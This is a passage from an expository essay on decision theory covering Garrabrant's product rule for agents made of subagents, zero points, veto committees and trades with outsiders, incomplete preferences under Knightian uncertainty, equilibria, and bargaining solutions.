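California itself is worth 3 to Alice and 12 to Bob. The couple would choose Boston if there were no chance of an offer, but given that chance, they plan to go to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. Bob already expects to do very well, so it seems fair for Alice to get her way when there is no offer.

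If the offer falls through, a trader might try to exploit the couple by charging a penny to change the plan from Atlanta to Boston. A couple that compared the two cities again at that point would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuses because it sticks to the plan it made before it knew whether the offer would come through. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. Bob accepts a worse city in this case because the plan gave him a large chance of California, and the couple counts that chance when judging what is fair.

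This defence relies on commitment, as the members' bet on the colour of the cake did. Once the offer has fallen through, Bob would gain by reopening the question. Garrabrant goes further and argues that the couple might choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed this case, because they would have agreed to it if they had. That is harder to accept, because Bob can reasonably be asked to keep a promise he made in return for something, but here he made none.

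One commenter on the essays argues that Independence survives if we describe the outcomes more fully. The couple could have a utility function that values Atlanta more highly when there is no job offer. But they would choose Boston if California had never been possible, so the description would also have to include whether an offer could have come. As with the pizza committee's history, this restores a consistent ranking, but it no longer ranks the things the agent is choosing between. In the table, Alice's utility counts about 1.3 times as much as Bob's when the couple picks Boston, and about 3.1 times as much when they pick the plan with Atlanta. No fixed weighting of their utilities for the cities alone explains both choices.

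Another commenter points out that Bob could compensate Alice. Suppose he can transfer utility to her one for one. After a failed offer, they could move to Boston and he could transfer 1.5 to her. She would have 4.5 and he would have 2.5, which is better for both than Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and then share it out. His example assumes that they can't do this efficiently, which is more plausible when they are choosing a home than when they are choosing an investment.

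A third reply is that the product rule is a reasonable procedure for a group, but we shouldn't call its results preferences. Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob should have preferences if the couple doesn't. That presumably depends on whether Bob is also made up of members with conflicting interests. If he is, the argument for fairness between spouses could also apply between them.

### Saving the world or playing video games

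Garrabrant applies the rule to a person with two goals. One member, with 2/3 of the weight, wants to save the world, and the other, with 1/3, wants to play video games. The person will be in one of five equally likely worlds. In world i, they spend a share pᵢ of their time trying to save the world and the rest playing, and their chance of saving it is proportional to i times pᵢ.

Leaving out constants, the first member's utility is S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅, and the second's is V = 5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅. The committee maximises S^(2/3) × V^(1/3). The best plan doesn't depend on how many people would benefit from saving the world, because multiplying S by any positive number doesn't change which plan maximises the product.

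If the members bargained separately in each world, they would spend 2/3 of their time saving it, which gives S = 10 and V = 1.67. They can both do better by bargaining before they know which world they are in. The best plan is then to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5, which gives S = 12 and V = 2.

The plan gives each world entirely to work or entirely to play because an hour of play is worth the same in every world, while the value of an hour of work varies. At the solution, the first member's weight per unit of utility is (2/3)/12, or 1/18, and the second's is (1/3)/2, or 1/6. One unit of play therefore counts as much as three units of S. Work is worth less than that in worlds 1 and 2 and more in worlds 4 and 5. In world 3 the two are worth the same, but working any less there would lower S and raise V, which would make work worth more than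 play.

Garrabrant thinks that this treats the second member unfairly. Someone who wants to play video games wants to play them in the world they are actually in, and gets nothing from extra play in worlds that don't exist. He therefore replaces the second member with five, one for each world, who each have 1/15 of the weight and a utility of 1 − pᵢ. The committee's plan changes:

| World | Share of time on saving it, one gaming member | Share of time on saving it, five gaming members |
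|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

We can check this using the fact that a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The first member now has ten times the weight of each of the others, so we take S ten times and add 10(1 − p₁), 20(1 − p₂), 30(1 − p₃), 40(1 − p₄) and 50(1 − p₅) to the list. The constant factors 10 to 50 don't affect which plan is best. These fifteen numbers always add up to 150, so their geometric mean is at most 10. It reaches 10 when they are all equal, which requires pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

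No world can now be devoted entirely to work, because that would give one of the gaming members 0 and make the product 0. World 1 can still be devoted entirely to play, because the member who wants to save the world cares only about the total across worlds.

The product rule also creates a difficulty, because its result can depend on how finely we divide a person into members. In the example, splitting the gaming member into five lowers S from 12 to 10 and raises the total amount of play from 2 to about 2.28. Under the weighted-sum rule, the same split would change nothing if each part kept the same weight per unit of utility, because the five utilities add up to V. A person's choices don't always determine who their members are, so somebody has to decide how finely to divide the person. Garrabrant treats this as a decision about where to demand fairness. We add utilities inside a member,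 which lets one part gain at another's expense, and multiply them between members. He has no general rule for making this decision, and thinks it depends on the context.

### Where is zero?

The product rule also depends on each member's zero point. In the first version of the example, both zero points were the worst possible outcomes. If the member who wants to save the world could instead get S = 6 without any agreement, the committee maximises (S − 6)^(2/3) × V^(1/3). The person then spends a third of their time in world 2 on saving it, as well as all their time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. That member gets more than before because its fallback is better, even though the weights and tastes are unchanged.

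A committee that maximises a weighted sum can ignore zero points, because adding a constant to a member's utility changes every option's score by the same amount. Zero points do affect which option has the highest product, so members of a committee that maximises the product have a reason to exaggerate what they could get without a deal. The product rule also excludes any option below a member's zero point. Otherwise, an option worth −3 to one member and −4 to the other would have a product of 12 and might beat one that was good for both. If the zero point is the status quo, this restriction gives every member a veto, and the committee uses the product to rank the options nobody vetoes.

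Money and other quantities that can't be negative have an obvious zero. For utilities in general, Garrabrant suggests setting zero using some default world that is achievable and could leave everyone at zero or better, but he doesn't say how to find it. For a couple or a firm, we can ask what the members would do if they separated. It is less clear what a person's subagent that wants to play video games would get if it couldn't reach an agreement with the others.

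*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a reconstruction from December 2025, finds that the problem gets worse with more members. With two members, the fallback is that each acts alone. With three, two of them might continue without the third, so what the third gets depends on whether the other two form a coalition. The essay simplifies by assuming that if any member refuses, everyone acts alone, and lists the general case as an open question.

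Because of fallbacks, the outcome can also depend on whether members bargain as individuals or in groups. Suppose that four people form two pairs. One deal gives the pairs products of 6 and 6, and another gives them 10 and 4. If all four bargain together, they choose the second deal, since 40 is more than 36. Now suppose that the pairs bargain with each other, and that without a deal the first pair would have a product of 0 and the second a product of 3. Their gains are 6 and 3 from the first deal and 10 and 1 from the second, so they choose the first, since 18 is more than 10. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* observes that bargaining between groups doesn't generally reproduce bargaining among all their members, which counts against the hope that the same rule works at every level.

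### Formal work since the essays

Garrabrant told a reader that he had mainly collected related ideas without giving them much theoretical grounding. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* builds the rule from ordinary maximisers and derives Kelly betting and Thompson sampling from it, but leaves open how to make such an agent consistent enough that it can't be exploited. *Coalitional agency*, which seeks a theory of agents as coalitions, cites Garrabrant's essays as a significant influence but does not yet offer a formal model.

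Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, do offer one, though it differs from Garrabrant's. They describe each member as a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, which serves both as what the member predicts and as what it wants. A member's utility from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). The committee's distribution is a weighted geometric average of its members':

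P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z,

where the weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher when P determines the outcome than when its own distribution does.

Suppose two friends are deciding how to spend an evening. Both give dinner 80%. The first gives the cinema 19% and a concert 1%, and the second does the opposite. With equal weights, the committee gives dinner about 90% and the other two about 5% each. Each friend's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because both like dinner and the committee chooses it more often than either would alone. If the committee took an ordinary average instead, dinner would stay at 80%, the other two would get 10% each, and each friend's expected utility would fall to −0.81.

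Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. With only two possible outcomes, geometric averaging can't do this for two members with different distributions either, because the committee's probabilities lie between theirs and at least one member's preferred outcome becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, geometric averaging can make everyone better off, as in the example, but for some sets of members no positive weights achieve this.

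These gains depend on the generous assumption that each friend, acting alone, would draw an evening at random from their own distribution instead of choosing dinner. A friend who always chose dinner would have an expected utility of log 0.8, or −0.22, and no committee could improve on that. The model also multiplies within each outcome, before averaging over chance. Its committee acts randomly because the model turns utilities into probabilities, not because a lottery is fairer to its members.

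The model avoids one problem with bargaining between groups, because the committee's distribution stays the same if we replace a member with several who have the same total weight and whose geometric average reproduces that member's distribution. But Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from joining a larger group while one of that member's parts loses. A committee that looks only at its combined score could therefore accept a deal with an outsider that one of its members would have vetoed.

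## Which trades with an outsider does a committee block?

Suppose a committee has two members with equal weights, and the status quo is worth 2 to each. An outsider makes four separate offers, each of which would replace the status quo. The product rule also requires a zero point for each member, so suppose each would get 0 if the committee broke up.

| Offer | Sum | Product | Weighted-sum rule | Product rule | Veto rule |
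|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | | | |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| (7, 1) | 8 | 7 | Accepts | Accepts | Blocks |
| (8, 1) | 9 | 8 | Accepts | Accepts | Blocks |
| (5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 | Accepts | Blocks | Blocks |

The rules differ in how far one member's gain can make up for another's loss. If an offer would take member 2 down to 1, the weighted-sum committee accepts it when member 1 would get more than 3, and the product committee accepts it when member 1 would get more than 4. If member 2 would go down to 0.5, member 1 would have to get more than 3.5 under the weighted-sum rule and more than 8 under the product rule. If member 2 would go down to 0, the weighted-sum committee accepts when member 1 would get more than 4, but the product committee rejects the offer however much member 1 would get. The veto committee rejects any offer that would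 leave a member worse off, however small the loss and however large the other member's gain.

From this status quo, the weighted-sum committee accepts every offer that the product committee accepts, because two positive numbers with a product above 4 always have a sum above 4. This depends on the members starting out equal. From (6, 1), a move to (3, 3) raises the product from 6 to 9 but lowers the sum from 7 to 6, so the product committee accepts the deal and the weighted-sum committee blocks it.

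Bade and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, compare similar rules for families whose members share one bundle of goods, such as a house and its garden. They show that every member finds one bundle at least as good as another exactly when every complete ranking that respects the members' shared preferences ranks it at least as high. For example, (7, 1) is a loss under a ranking that uses a weighted sum and counts member 2 ten times as much as member 1, because the sum falls from 22 to 17.

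### Sweetening the wrong part of an offer

If an outsider's offer of (7, 1) fails, raising it to (8, 1) does not help, because member 1 had no objection in the first place. Even (100, 1) would fail. A weighted sum rejects (7, 1) if member 2 has more than five times the weight of member 1, and rejects (8, 1) if member 2 has more than six times the weight. Offering member 1 more leaves fewer weightings that reject the offer, but some always remain unless the outsider also raises member 2's amount from 1 to 2.

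A refusal doesn't prove that the outsider is facing a committee. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler 2008) describes an agent with a single utility function that leaves its status quo only for something better by at least some minimum amount. Suppose its utility is the sum of the two numbers and the minimum is 4.5. It refuses (7, 1), which is better by 4, but accepts (8, 1), which is better by 5. Any large enough sweetener works on this agent. The outsider can therefore learn more by improving different parts of an offer in turn than by repeatedly improving the same part.

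Refusals are also less informative than acceptances. If an agent trades x for y, and would have kept y had it started with y, Mandler thinks we can reasonably conclude that it prefers y to x. If it refuses to trade x for y, it may prefer x or may be unable to compare the two.

An outsider trading with a person may not have to satisfy every subagent. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggests that the only subagents that matter are those strong enough to block the particular decision. The others don't care about it or can't stop it, so the subagents with a veto may differ from one decision to the next.

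Satisfying a divided committee can cost more than satisfying a united one. Bade and Segal-Halevi imagine three families. One cares only about giving to charity, one cares only about buying modern art, and one has members of each kind. If the first two families each spend 100, the mixed family must spend 100 on charity and 100 on art for none of its members to envy another family.

### Combining offers that fail separately

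From here on, the members' gains and losses are easier to work with than their final utilities. The offer (7, 1) brings gains of (5, −1). Suppose the outsider can also offer a deal with gains of (−1, 5). The committee blocks each deal on its own. But if the members' utilities add up across the two deals, the package brings gains of (4, 4), and both members accept it.

The deals don't have to be the same size. If the outsider scales the deal that favours member 2 by a factor k, the package brings 5 − k to member 1 and 5k − 1 to member 2, so any k from 0.2 to 5 works. In general, deals with gains of (a, −b) and (−c, d) can form an acceptable package if and only if ad ≥ bc. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the members' gains is negative for both deals. It is then negative for any combination of them, so at least one member loses. Deals of (1, −2) and (−2, 1) fail because the equally weighted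 sum is −1 for each.

If a weighted-sum committee would refuse each of several deals separately, it also refuses them as a package, since deals that each lower the sum also lower it together. A product committee sometimes accepts the package. Starting from (2, 2), where the product is 4, it refuses a deal that leads to (5, 0.5) and one that leads to (0.5, 5), because each lowers the product to 2.5. But if the gains and losses from the two deals add up, accepting both leads to (3.5, 3.5), which raises the product to 12.25.

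The veto committee has to get both deals or neither. If it carried out only the one that favours member 1, it would be at (7, 1), and member 1 would then veto the other deal to avoid losing 1. If the deals can't happen simultaneously, the members need a binding contract like the one for two swaps. If the outsider can carry out only one of the deals, a fair coin toss between them gives each member an expected gain of 2. Both would agree to the toss, but the loser would have to honour the result.

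### Paying a member to agree

Members can also unblock a deal with a side payment. Suppose member 1 gives up s units of utility, perhaps by handing over money or taking on a chore, and a fraction r of this reaches member 2. How much r has to be for a given deal is easy to work out for two members. (The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.)

A deal with gains of (g₁, g₂) leaves the members with g₁ − s and g₂ + rs after the payment. If member 1 gains from the deal and member 2 loses, the payment can be at most g₁ and has to be at least −g₂/r. A suitable payment exists if

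rg₁ + g₂ ≥ 0.

With gains of (5, −1), this means 5r − 1 ≥ 0, so r must be at least 0.2. At exactly 0.2, member 1 has to give up its whole gain. At 0.5, member 1 can pay anything from 2 to 5, and the members still have to bargain over the amount.

If member 2 gains and member 1 loses, the condition is g₁ + rg₂ ≥ 0. The committee accepts a deal exactly when both inequalities hold. If we plot g₁ horizontally and g₂ vertically, the acceptable deals at r = 0 fill the upper right quarter of the plane, where nobody loses. As r rises, the bottom edge of this region tilts down and the left edge tilts outwards by the same angle. At r = 0.5, the region spans about 143 degrees, up from 90 degrees at r = 0. At r = 1, both conditions become g₁ + g₂ ≥ 0, and the region is half the plane. The veto committee then accepts the same deals as a committee that adds up its members' utilities with equal weights.

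Even with a small r, a larger gain for member 1 can lead the committee to accept a trade it would otherwise block. If a tenth of what member 1 gives up reaches member 2, the committee still blocks (7, 1) and (8, 1), but it accepts (12, 1), because member 1's gain of 10 is just enough to cover member 2's loss of 1.

The rate need not be the same in both directions, since each member's units are arbitrary. Suppose a pound is always worth 2 to member 1 and 1 to member 2. Member 2 then gains half the utility member 1 gives up when member 1 pays, and member 1 gains twice what member 2 gives up when member 2 pays. Both conditions become g₁ + 2g₂ ≥ 0, a weighted sum that counts member 2 twice as much as member 1. The members never agreed on these weights, which follow from what money is worth to each of them. If part of every payment is lost, for example to fees, the committee still refuses some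 deals in both directions. And if member 1 has little money, it may not be able to compensate member 2 for a large loss, however efficient the payments are.

Some gains can't be passed on directly. A family shares one garden, so a member who likes it can't give another member part of that enjoyment, though they can offer something else. An agent that merely chooses like a committee has no members who could compensate each other.

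### When beliefs hold the vetoes

Economists have studied blocked trades mostly in individuals who aren't sure of the odds. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops Completeness from a standard theory of choice and adds an inertia assumption, under which a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley gives three ways to make inertia precise in the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), and argues that inertia is rational.

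Such a person has a whole set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Each distribution acts like a committee member with a veto. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a certain firm survives the year. Carol thinks the chance of this could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and she cares only about expected money. She will buy tickets for less than 0.3 and sell them for more than 0.6, but she does nothing at any price in between. If she had a single probability, she would have a reason to trade at every price except one.

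Dan thinks the chance is between 0.5 and 0.8. He will pay Carol at most 0.5 for a ticket, but she wants at least 0.6. He won't sell her one either, because he wants at least 0.8 and she will pay at most 0.3. If Dan's range were 0.7 to 0.8, she could sell him a ticket for 0.65, and both would be better off by their own estimates.

Carlier and Dana prove a general version of this in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known* (2012). Some trade is better for every party, by all of that party's utility functions, if and only if no single set of relative valuations is acceptable to everyone. The result requires that extra units never become more valuable as someone gets more of them. Each party's utility functions must also form a closed and bounded set that includes all mixtures of its members.

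Three parties can sometimes agree on a trade even when each pair has a valuation in common and so would block any trade between just the two of them. Suppose one of three horses will win a race. Each of three bettors is sure that a different horse will lose, but has no idea which of the other two will win. No two of them can make a bet that both prefer, because both think the horse ruled out by the third may be certain to win, and in that case one can gain only what the other loses. But all three can agree to a bet in which each bettor pays 2 if the horse that bettor ruled out wins, and receives 1 otherwise. The payments balance whichever horse wins, and every bettor is sure of gaining 1.

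### Markets that stop trading

Carlier and Dana also find that, under similar conditions, a market equilibrium among agents with sets of utility functions is an equilibrium among ordinary maximisers who each have one function from the corresponding set, and vice versa. An observer who sees only the prices and final holdings therefore can't tell whether the traders have gaps in their preferences.

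The single function that fits may be a mixture that matches no individual member. In one of Carlier and Dana's examples, a trader has a range of possible attitudes to risk. One efficient way of sharing a risk with this trader wouldn't be efficient under any one of these attitudes, but it is efficient under an average of two of them.

These equilibria include trades that a veto committee would refuse. An equilibrium requires only that nobody can afford anything they prefer to what they end up with, so traders may end up with something they don't prefer to what they started with. If tickets cost 0.5, Carol meets this requirement whether she buys, sells or does nothing, because she can't rank any of these against the others. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) finds that uncertainty of this kind leaves equilibrium prices and holdings undetermined, whatever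 the traders start with. It also gives conditions under which nobody trades certain assets.

Inertia, the assumption that people trade only when they prefer the result to what they started with, rules out many of these equilibria. *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2012) reports that Rigotti and Shannon proved that if no trade is an equilibrium, it is the only equilibrium with inertia. Equilibria are efficient, so if no trade is an equilibrium, trading cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But with inertia, any trade people accepted would make them better off and nobody worse off.

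Dana and Riedel show that trade can stop in one part of a market while it continues in another. In their model, two people's incomes vary in opposite ways, so they could insure each other completely. Each income has a risky part with known odds and an uncertain part whose average could be anywhere between −κ and κ. In every equilibrium, they fully insure the risky part. If κ is at most 1, but not if it is higher, there is an equilibrium with inertia in which they also fully insure the uncertain part. If κ is 1 or more, there is one in which they don't insure the uncertain part at all.

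With only one period, each part of the income has a variance of 1, and the model's utility function makes each unit of variance as bad as a certain loss of 1/2. If the uncertain part has an average of m, the whole income is as good as a sure payment of m − 1, while full insurance gives a sure 0. Under the most optimistic belief, m is κ, so if κ is above 1, the person prefers to keep the income, and preferring this under one belief is enough to block the trade.

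Inertia still doesn't lead to a unique outcome. Dana and Riedel find infinitely many equilibria with inertia that are close to full insurance when κ is between 0 and 1, and infinitely many with very little insurance of the uncertain part when κ is 1 or more.

These results apply only partly to committees of people, because people can trade among themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob, a couple, own five tickets each and split every deal equally. Alice thinks the firm's chance of survival is 0.3, and Bob thinks it is 0.6. Like Carol, they refuse to trade with an outsider at any price in between. But Bob could buy Alice's tickets for 0.45 each, and both would expect to gain. If he then trades with his own money, the couple will sell tickets for anything above 0.6 and buy them for anything below it. The range of prices at which they refuse to trade shrinks to a single price. Carol can't shrink her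 range this way, because she holds all the beliefs herself and has no one to trade with inside the committee.

### How many outcomes nobody can improve on

Because committees block some trades, many different allocations can be efficient. Mandler describes a person as a set of selves who choose at different times or in different circumstances, and counts the person as better off only if no self objects. With complete, well-behaved preferences, the efficient allocations of goods among I people form a set of dimension I − 1. When each self has a veto, they can form a set of dimension L(I − 1), where L is the number of goods, which is the same dimension as the set of all allocations. For two people and two goods, the efficient allocations can then fill an area instead of lying on a curve.

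The expansion comes from gaps between buying and selling prices. Suppose someone would pay at most 2 for an extra unit of environmental quality but would demand at least 5 to give one up. At any price between 2 and 5, they neither buy nor sell. If everyone's price ranges overlap by some margin, they still overlap after a small change in who owns what, so the new allocation is efficient too.

Even a small disagreement among the selves can make every allocation efficient, according to the published version of Mandler (2014). For example, suppose a trader always values an apple at 1 pear, and an outsider always values one at 1.05. They will trade until the trader has no apples left or the outsider has no pears. If a veto committee whose members value an apple at 0.9 and 1.1 pears replaces the trader, it won't sell an apple for less than 1.1 pears or buy one for more than 0.9. It and the outsider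 then can't trade at any price, so every division of the fruit is efficient.

Efficiency is therefore a weak reason to favor an allocation in such an economy. Mandler points out that if a government has chosen an efficient allocation and then a small externality such as a little pollution appears, the allocation typically remains efficient. The usual argument for correcting the externality no longer applies, because any correction would harm somebody's self at some moment.

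Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, proposes narrowing the choice by adding up people's utilities separately for each group of goods. A planner sends health care where it does the most good, and does the same with schooling, without having to decide how much health a person should give up for schooling. If the value of each group doesn't depend on the others, and extra units are worth less and less, exactly one allocation is best. The planner does have to compare different people's gains, which vetoes don't require. People with vetoes may also refuse to move to the best allocation, so this method helps a planner more than an outsider who needs the committee's consent.

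### The order of offers

Suppose the committee with a status quo of (2, 2) receives offers of (5, 2) and (2, 4). It would accept either one, but if (5, 2) comes first, member 1 then vetoes (2, 4), and if (2, 4) comes first, member 2 then vetoes (5, 2). An outsider who prefers one of the two outcomes can therefore get it by offering it first. Under the other two rules, the committee ends up with (5, 2) in either order, because that outcome has the higher sum and product.

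A small early gain can also block a much larger one. Suppose the committee accepts (3, 2) and is then offered (2.5, 6). Member 1 vetoes the new offer because it would lose 0.5, although both members would have accepted it from the original status quo. A rival could therefore protect its position by giving member 1 a modest improvement before a competitor arrives. The members could still agree to the larger deal if member 2 made a side payment to member 1, provided at least an eighth of what member 2 gave up reached member 1.

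As with the pizzas, though, no order of offers can leave either member worse off than at the start.

Splitting up a package can matter as much as the order. In the one-period version of Dana and Riedel's model with κ = 0.75, the whole income is worth only −0.25 even under the most optimistic belief, so each person accepts an offer to insure everything. If they can insure the risky part first, they accept, since this is worth 1/2 under every belief. But they then refuse to insure the uncertain part that remains, because it is worth m − 1/2, or 0.25 under the most optimistic belief. In the package, the benefit of removing the risk made up for giving up an uncertain income that might have been good. After the first trade they already have that benefit, so it no longer gives them a reason to insure the rest.

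## What terms does a committee end up with?

Knowing every offer a committee would block may not be enough to predict which of the remaining deals it will reach. To predict what several players will do, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would prefer to change its own choice while the others keep theirs. (Nash's bargaining solution is a different idea.) The definition also works for a player with gaps in its preferences. A veto committee meets its condition if no change the committee could make on its own would benefit one member without harming another.

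### One equilibrium for each weighting

Lloyd Shapley published a study of contests between such players in a naval research journal in 1959. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) quotes his motivation, which was that a payoff may combine amounts of men, ships and money "whose relative values cannot be ascertained". Shapley let the players randomise among a finite number of actions. As with the plans of a contracting committee, each player's equilibrium choice then maximises some weighted sum, given what the other player does. The equilibria of Shapley's games are the equilibria of ordinary games in which each player adopts some weighting of its payoffs.

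Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) proves a more general result. Giving each player a completion of its preferences produces an ordinary game, and the equilibria of all such games, taken together, are exactly the equilibria of the original. Every equilibrium of a completed game is an equilibrium of the original because a completion keeps every preference a player already has, so a player who can't gain by switching under the completion couldn't gain before. Conversely, if no available option beats a player's choice, we can add a preference for that choice over every other available option without creating a cycle, so some completion ranks it first. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) extends the result to preferences that aren't fully transitive.

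Bade also shows that weighted sums are the only completions we need if the members' utilities are concave, meaning that a mixture of two choices gives each member at least the average of the two choices' utilities.

To see how much difference the gaps make, suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. Firm 2 cares only about profit. Firm 1's owners want profit and its managers want revenue, and each group can veto a change of output. If the managers' goal has weight w and the owners' goal has weight 1 − w, firm 1 behaves as if each unit cost 3(1 − w). Its best output is then (9 + 3w − q₂)/2, where q₂ is firm 2's output, and firm 2's best output is (9 − q₁)/2, where q₁ is firm 1's output. Together these give q₁ = 3 + 2w and q₂ = 3 − w.

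| Managers' weight | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's revenue | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 22 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 4 |

If firm 1 cared only about profit, the top row would be the only equilibrium. With two groups that can each veto a change, firm 1 can produce any amount from 3 to 5 in equilibrium, and firm 2's profit can be anything from 4 to 9. Firm 1's owners can also earn more with the managers' influence than without it, because firm 2 cuts its output when it expects firm 1 to produce more. But the preferences don't guarantee this, since the top row is still an equilibrium.

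Gaps therefore make predictions less precise. *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) notes that a player with gaps prefers fewer changes, so more combinations of choices are stable, and that the usual methods for narrowing down equilibria look less promising than one might hope. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* goes beyond equilibria by comparing whole sets of possible payoffs and estimating the worst that a player's strategy could lead to. An outsider facing firm 1 might similarly plan for a profit of 4 rather than guess which equilibrium will occur.

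### An equilibrium that no weighting yields

Firm 1 could choose any output, and its members' utilities were concave. Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, consider games without this convenient structure. In their example, two firms that care about both profit and revenue can each choose only a low, medium or high output. One firm does best on both counts by producing 6 units, whatever its rival does. The rival's cost is 1.82 a unit, and it faces these options:

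| Rival's output | Price | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.18 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.76 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.04 | 7.5 |

Any of the three outputs gives an equilibrium, because more revenue always comes with less profit. Yet no weighted sum of profit and revenue is highest at an output of 2. Revenue would need at least 3.55 times the weight of profit for an output of 2 to score above 1, but at most about 0.65 times for it to score above 3. Economists who modelled firms like this in the 1980s used weighted sums, which would miss the equilibrium at 2.

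Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues get the middle output with a different kind of score. They take an output of 2 as a reference point and score each output by its change in profit or its change in revenue, whichever is worse. An output of 2 scores 0, an output of 1 scores −0.4 because of the lost revenue, and an output of 3 scores −0.72 because of the lost profit. This score works much like the veto rule with an output of 2 as the status quo, since a switch gets a negative score exactly when it makes one of the groups worse off. The product rule also chooses the middle output if the zero points are a profit of 2.04 and a revenue of 6, because the other two outputs then each have a product of zero.

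The middle output is no longer an equilibrium if the rival can toss a coin. A fair toss between outputs of 1 and 3 gives an average profit of 3.11 and an average revenue of 6.75, both higher than with an output of 2. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues prove that in finite games, the equilibria that weighted sums miss are essentially those that disappear when players can randomise. No equilibrium disappears this way when each player has a single utility function. Modelling a committee as using some unknown weighted sum therefore assumes that its members are willing to settle disputes by lottery, and a firm's owners and managers may well not be.

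### A range of bargains

In these games each player chooses its own action, but parties to a bargain have to choose a deal together. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, allow for gaps in that joint choice. Each party gets 0 without a deal and a positive utility from any deal. Nash's solution counts a move from deal x to deal y as an improvement if it raises the product of the utilities. We can also write this as a condition on the changes in their logarithms:

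(log y₁ − log x₁) + (log y₂ − log x₂) + … > 0.

Nakada and Nakamura keep the list of changes but replace the condition that they add up to more than zero. They say that y improves on x if the list of changes belongs to an "improving set" A, which has to meet three requirements:

- A contains every list in which all the changes are positive, and no list in which none of them is.
- If two lists are in A, so is their sum, which means that two improvements in a row also count as an improvement.
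- A is open, so a list in A stays in it after a small enough change.

A coarse Nash solution is the set of all deals that no other available deal improves on. If A contains only the lists in which everyone gains, the parties may end up with any deal for which no alternative is better for all of them. At the other extreme, A contains every list whose weighted total is positive, and the parties maximise a single weighted product. Intermediate solutions count a move as an improvement only if its total is positive under each of several weightings.

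Suppose two parties are dividing a pound, each values its share in proportion to its size, and the first party's weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. For a weight of w, the best split gives that party a share of w, so the solution contains every split that gives it between 40p and 60p. The parties may also settle anywhere in that range under a solution with a threshold, where a move counts as an improvement only if both parties gain or the product rises by more than about 4%. The range alone therefore doesn't show whether the parties disagree about the weights or, like Mandler's agent, don't act on small improvements.

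These solutions relax a requirement that Nash's solution meets. Suppose the parties might choose either of two deals, and a new deal becomes available. Under this requirement, if they might still choose one of the original two, they might still choose the other. Preferences with gaps can break this rule for a good reason. For example, once the egg plus a dollar is available, someone might still choose the album but not the plain egg.

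Nakada and Nakamura prove that every coarse solution includes all the deals that some weighted product selects. If the solution treats the parties alike, it includes the deals that Nash's solution selects. So gaps in preferences widen the range of predicted deals without necessarily shifting it in anyone's favour. To tell whether vetoes help a committee, we need to know more about how the negotiation works.

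### Can a veto win better terms?

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can benefit from having less freedom. If a government's negotiators can accept only terms that its legislature has authorised, the other side can't expect to talk them into more concessions. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture.

In Nash's model, whether a member's veto gets its side a larger share depends on why the member objects. Suppose two sides are dividing a pound, neither gets anything without a deal, and a member of one side vetoes any share x below 0.6. If the veto simply rules out those deals, the remaining deal with the highest product of shares, x(1 − x), is x = 0.6, so this side gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. A veto on shares below 0.4 would make no difference, because the parties would have agreed on 0.5 anyway. If the member objects because the side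 can get that much elsewhere, the amount becomes the side's disagreement point, or fallback. Its share then rises to 0.7 with a fallback of 0.4 and to 0.8 with a fallback of 0.6.

*Alliances and negotiations* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) finds that alliances such as trade unions and political parties use more aggressive tactics when they decide by unanimity than when they decide by majority. According to *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023), this is because unanimity in effect lets the most aggressive member set the group's bargaining stance.

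We can see how this works in the standard model of haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 and Carraro, Marchiori and Sgobbi (2005), in *Advances in Negotiation Theory*, set out in detail. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a pound, and each round of delay makes any agreement worth less to them. Suppose one side is an alliance of three members who all benefit from its share, as workers all benefit from a higher wage rate. After one round of delay, a given share is worth 90% as much to the most patient member, 80% to the next and 50% to the least patient. It is worth 80% as much to the outsider. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from Manzini and Mariotti.)

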